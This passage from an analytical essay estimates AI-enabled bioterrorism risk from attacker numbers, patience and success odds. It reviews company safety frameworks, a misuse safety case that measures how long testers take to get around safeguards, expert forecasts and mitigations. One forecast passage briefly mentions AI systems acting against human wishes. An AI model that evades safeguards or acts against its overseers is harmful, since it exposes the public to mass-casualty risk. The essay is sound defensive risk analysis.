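The most detailed public estimate of the number of attackers assumes nearly the opposite about skilled people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that a person acting alone, or a very small group, would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It assumes that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are 10 times as likely to try as other science and engineering graduates, and 30 times as likely as everyone else.

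Righetti reasons that experts are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which makes trying more attractive. The two views are compatible if they concern different quantities. Amodei is discussing who wants mass death, while Righetti counts people who would put in at least a month of work. Experts might be less likely than other people to want mass death, but more likely to act if they do want it.

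Righetti then considered a future AI that would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a dangerous virus from 1% to 11% and help with the practical side of an attack. Righetti also doubled the assumed rate at which non-experts try, expecting that better odds would tempt more people. The risk shares in the table come from multiplying Righetti's central estimates.

| Group | Number of people | Attempts per million people a year, before and after | Share of epidemic risk, before and after |
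|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 74% and 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 and 0.06 | 19% and 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 and 0.02 | 6% and 18% |

AI makes people without expert training the source of most of the risk, even in a model where experts are the most likely to try. This strengthens the case for abundance. If prosperity halved the attempt rates of both non-expert groups and left the biologists' rate unchanged, the risk would fall by about 13% before the AI and 39% after it. Even with that 39% reduction, the risk would be about four times today's.

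Easier access to equipment could reverse that gain. Righetti counts only people who could afford the equipment, roughly three in ten of the least specialised group. If abundance let everyone in that group afford it, the number counted would more than triple. Even if abundance also halved their willingness to try, the group would make about two thirds more attempts than before.

The estimated risk depends heavily on how many more non-experts would try. Using Righetti's central estimates for everything else, the yearly chance of an epidemic with the AI would be about 0.7% if non-experts' attempt rates stayed the same, 1.1% if they doubled, and nearly 7% if they rose to the experts' rate. Amodei argues that non-experts are the more willing group, which gives some reason to take the 7% figure seriously, although he doesn't estimate a rate.

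### Patience

Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and many may lack the patience to work on an attack for months, even with an AI guiding them. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Biological weapons may also appeal to few of these attackers, because such weapons can infect the person using them, are hard to aim at particular people and don't suit military-style fantasies.

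Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection" because disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been patient. A catastrophe would require only one person or group with both the wish to kill as many people as possible and the means to do it. He also thinks advances in biology may eventually allow attacks on chosen groups, which would add another motive. He still thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the serious risk would build up across millions of people over several years.

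Righetti tried to measure would-be attackers' patience using past plots, records of terrorists' preparations and a survey of forecasters, and estimated that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would continue to three months, 16% to six, 8% to a year and 4% to two years. The one-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

The need for patience therefore reduces the danger a good deal but doesn't remove it. If 8% of the 9,900 people in the earlier example would keep going for a year, that would leave about 790, compared with 10 able attackers at the start. AI can also shorten the work. If it cut a project from a year to three months, four times as many people would see it through, even if nobody became more patient or more willing.

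Imitation can also change the chance of an attempt. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common. He sees no technological cause for the shift and thinks killers were copying one another. Similarly, a first successful biological attack could make others more likely to try, whether incomes were rising or falling.

### Intent in company frameworks

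AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes its purpose as tracking and preparing for "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later companion document on legal requirements, keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability thresholds apply to a source of risk and not to the risk itself, and that capability-based analyses often miss how attackers behave.

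Anthropic has moved somewhat towards assessing the risk as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports with outside review. Anthropic says the first report evaluates how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards in place.

A capability threshold can reasonably leave out the number of attackers, because a company can test its model but can't count the people who would like to misuse it. If the company relaxed its safeguards because attackers seemed rare, the safeguards could fail after one attack inspired many imitators. But a company using such a threshold would respond to the same capability in the same way even if abundance cut the number of willing attackers from 10,000 to 100.

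Whether a capability counts as severe can also depend on assumptions about intent. Righetti valued the additional deaths from the hypothetical AI at about $100 billion a year, which just meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If non-experts' attempt rates had stayed the same instead of doubling, the additional harm would have been about half as large, below that threshold.

### Intent in a safety case

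A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptably low risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. They considered novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counted as an attempt any effort lasting more than two weeks. Their estimate of the risk is

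*attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success*

In the risk model, experts estimate the number of attempts, which stays the same from year to year and doesn't depend on whether the AI is available. Attackers differ in how much time they will spend, and those who spend more are more likely to succeed. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up some of that time. The developer measures how long testers take to get around the safeguards, and the risk model adds that delay to each attacker's project.

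Suppose there are ten attempts a year. Five end within a month and never succeed, four last six months and have a 1% chance of success each, and one lasts a year and has a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.09 a year. If getting around the safeguards takes six months, the six-month attackers achieve nothing and the year-long attacker gets only six months of useful work, so the expected number falls to 0.01.

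Abundance might reduce the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed at ten. But a guaranteed income without work would give attackers more free time. If the four attackers who spend six months could each continue for a year, the expected number of successes with the safeguards in place would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. Anyone using such a model to estimate the effect of abundance would therefore have to change both the number of attempts and their length.

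A fixed number of attempts is also a poor assumption if AI leads more people to try, as Righetti expects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. A cautious number of attempts would be high enough to include people whom AI might encourage.

### Intent in risk models and forecasts

Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI include the number of attackers explicitly, multiplying it by the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these figures without AI, then estimate how AI would change them. This is close to the formula *W × a × s*, with damage added, and it would allow a separate estimate of how prosperity affects the number of attackers. So far they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, where the harm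 is financial and incidents are much more common.

The historical record gives only a rough upper limit on the yearly rate of successful biological attacks, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. At a hypothetical rate of 0.01 successes a year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is 74%, and at 0.05 it is still 22%. Thirty years without a success can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

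Righetti had to estimate the rate of attempts from loosely comparable events. Past cases of people who might have pursued an epidemic weapon suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science and engineering graduates a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. Official records may also miss many plots. About eight public cases in the United States this century have involved the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

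None of those comparisons measures how income affects the wish to attack. Wealth affects Righetti's calculation only by determining who can afford the equipment, so abundance can increase the estimated risk but not reduce it. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) produced broadly similar estimates, but they had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning. Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other terms.

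Forecasters in larger surveys usually estimate the total risk, so each makes an unstated guess about intent. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

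Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about large outbreaks. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double, on the assumption that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. The forecasters may have thought that only about a third of the risk depended on novices' skill. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and helping a novice barely changes the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory. The forecasters may also have doubted that many novices would try. It isn't possible to tell from their totals how much each reason mattered.

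*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute panel survey from May and June 2026, asked about AI-driven events of any kind that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of one by 2050. The panel most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by people ranked in a lower tier, along with transport accidents.

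The same panel compared a world of slow AI progress with one in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, roughly the condition that would make abundance possible. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the fast one. So if the experts expected prosperity to make people more peaceful, they expected the added dangers to outweigh that effect. But those dangers include accidents and AI systems acting against human wishes, so the comparison can't show whether the experts thought fewer people would want to cause harm.

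### What could lower each term

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of successful attacks. The measures differ in whom they reach and how much they could plausibly achieve.

| Measure | What it lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | *W*, among people with a material motive | Gives attackers time and money |
| Prevention aimed at status and isolation | *W* and *a* | Has to reach a few people among millions |
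| Safeguards on AI models | *s*, and perhaps *a* | Attackers can look for a less protected model |
| Screening of DNA orders | *s* | Protects only against some biological attacks |
| Outbreak detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Deaths from a successful attack | Can come too late |

Safeguards act directly on the chance of success, the term that AI is most likely to raise. In the opening example, AI increased that chance tenfold. If safeguards limited the increase to twofold, the expected number of attacks would be 0.02 a year, compared with 0.05 from halving the pool. Both measures together would bring it back to 0.01.

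How well safeguards work is disputed. Amodei writes that Anthropic's classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous answers about biological weapons, have generally held up well even against sophisticated attempts to evade them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that its protections meet the company's own standard. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that safeguards did not meaningfully stop novices from working on biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Amodei and this study could both be right, because the classifiers aim to block extended help with a weapon, not every question with a possible harmful use.

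The protection also depends on what other companies do. Classifiers add close to 5% to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei fears competitors will save money by omitting them. He therefore thinks governments may eventually have to require such safeguards.

Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one. In January 2026, Amodei noted that no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of a past pandemic virus. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed a central screening system and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Such rules would hinder both rich and poor attackers, including those whose wish to kill has nothing to do with money.

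Defences limit the damage if prevention fails. The Belfer Center proposes monitoring clinical records, waste water and the air for outbreaks, and Amodei also mentions air purification, rapid vaccine development and better protective equipment. These would help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents too. Amodei expects them to have limited effect for now, because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment very quickly.

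Money does not address the motives in most of the case histories, but prevention programmes that focus on status and isolation might. The therapy in Monrovia is one possible model, but nobody has tested such a programme on people who want to commit mass killings.

Targeted prevention would also be difficult because so few people are willing. Suppose a programme could identify the most isolated 1% of the 100 million people in the earlier example, and this group included a fifth of everyone who was willing. The programme would have to help a million people to reach about 2,000 willing ones, or one in 500. Most of the benefit would go to lonely people who were never going to hurt anyone, and that benefit alone may justify funding the programme.

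Reducing motive becomes more valuable as ability spreads. Righetti's baseline was about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only science and engineering graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left the figure below 10,000, and raising only their attempt rate to one in a million left it below 33,000. Raising both brought it to more than 100,000. A programme that kept the attempt rate low would therefore prevent many more deaths if AI had made the work easy than if almost everyone who tried would fail.
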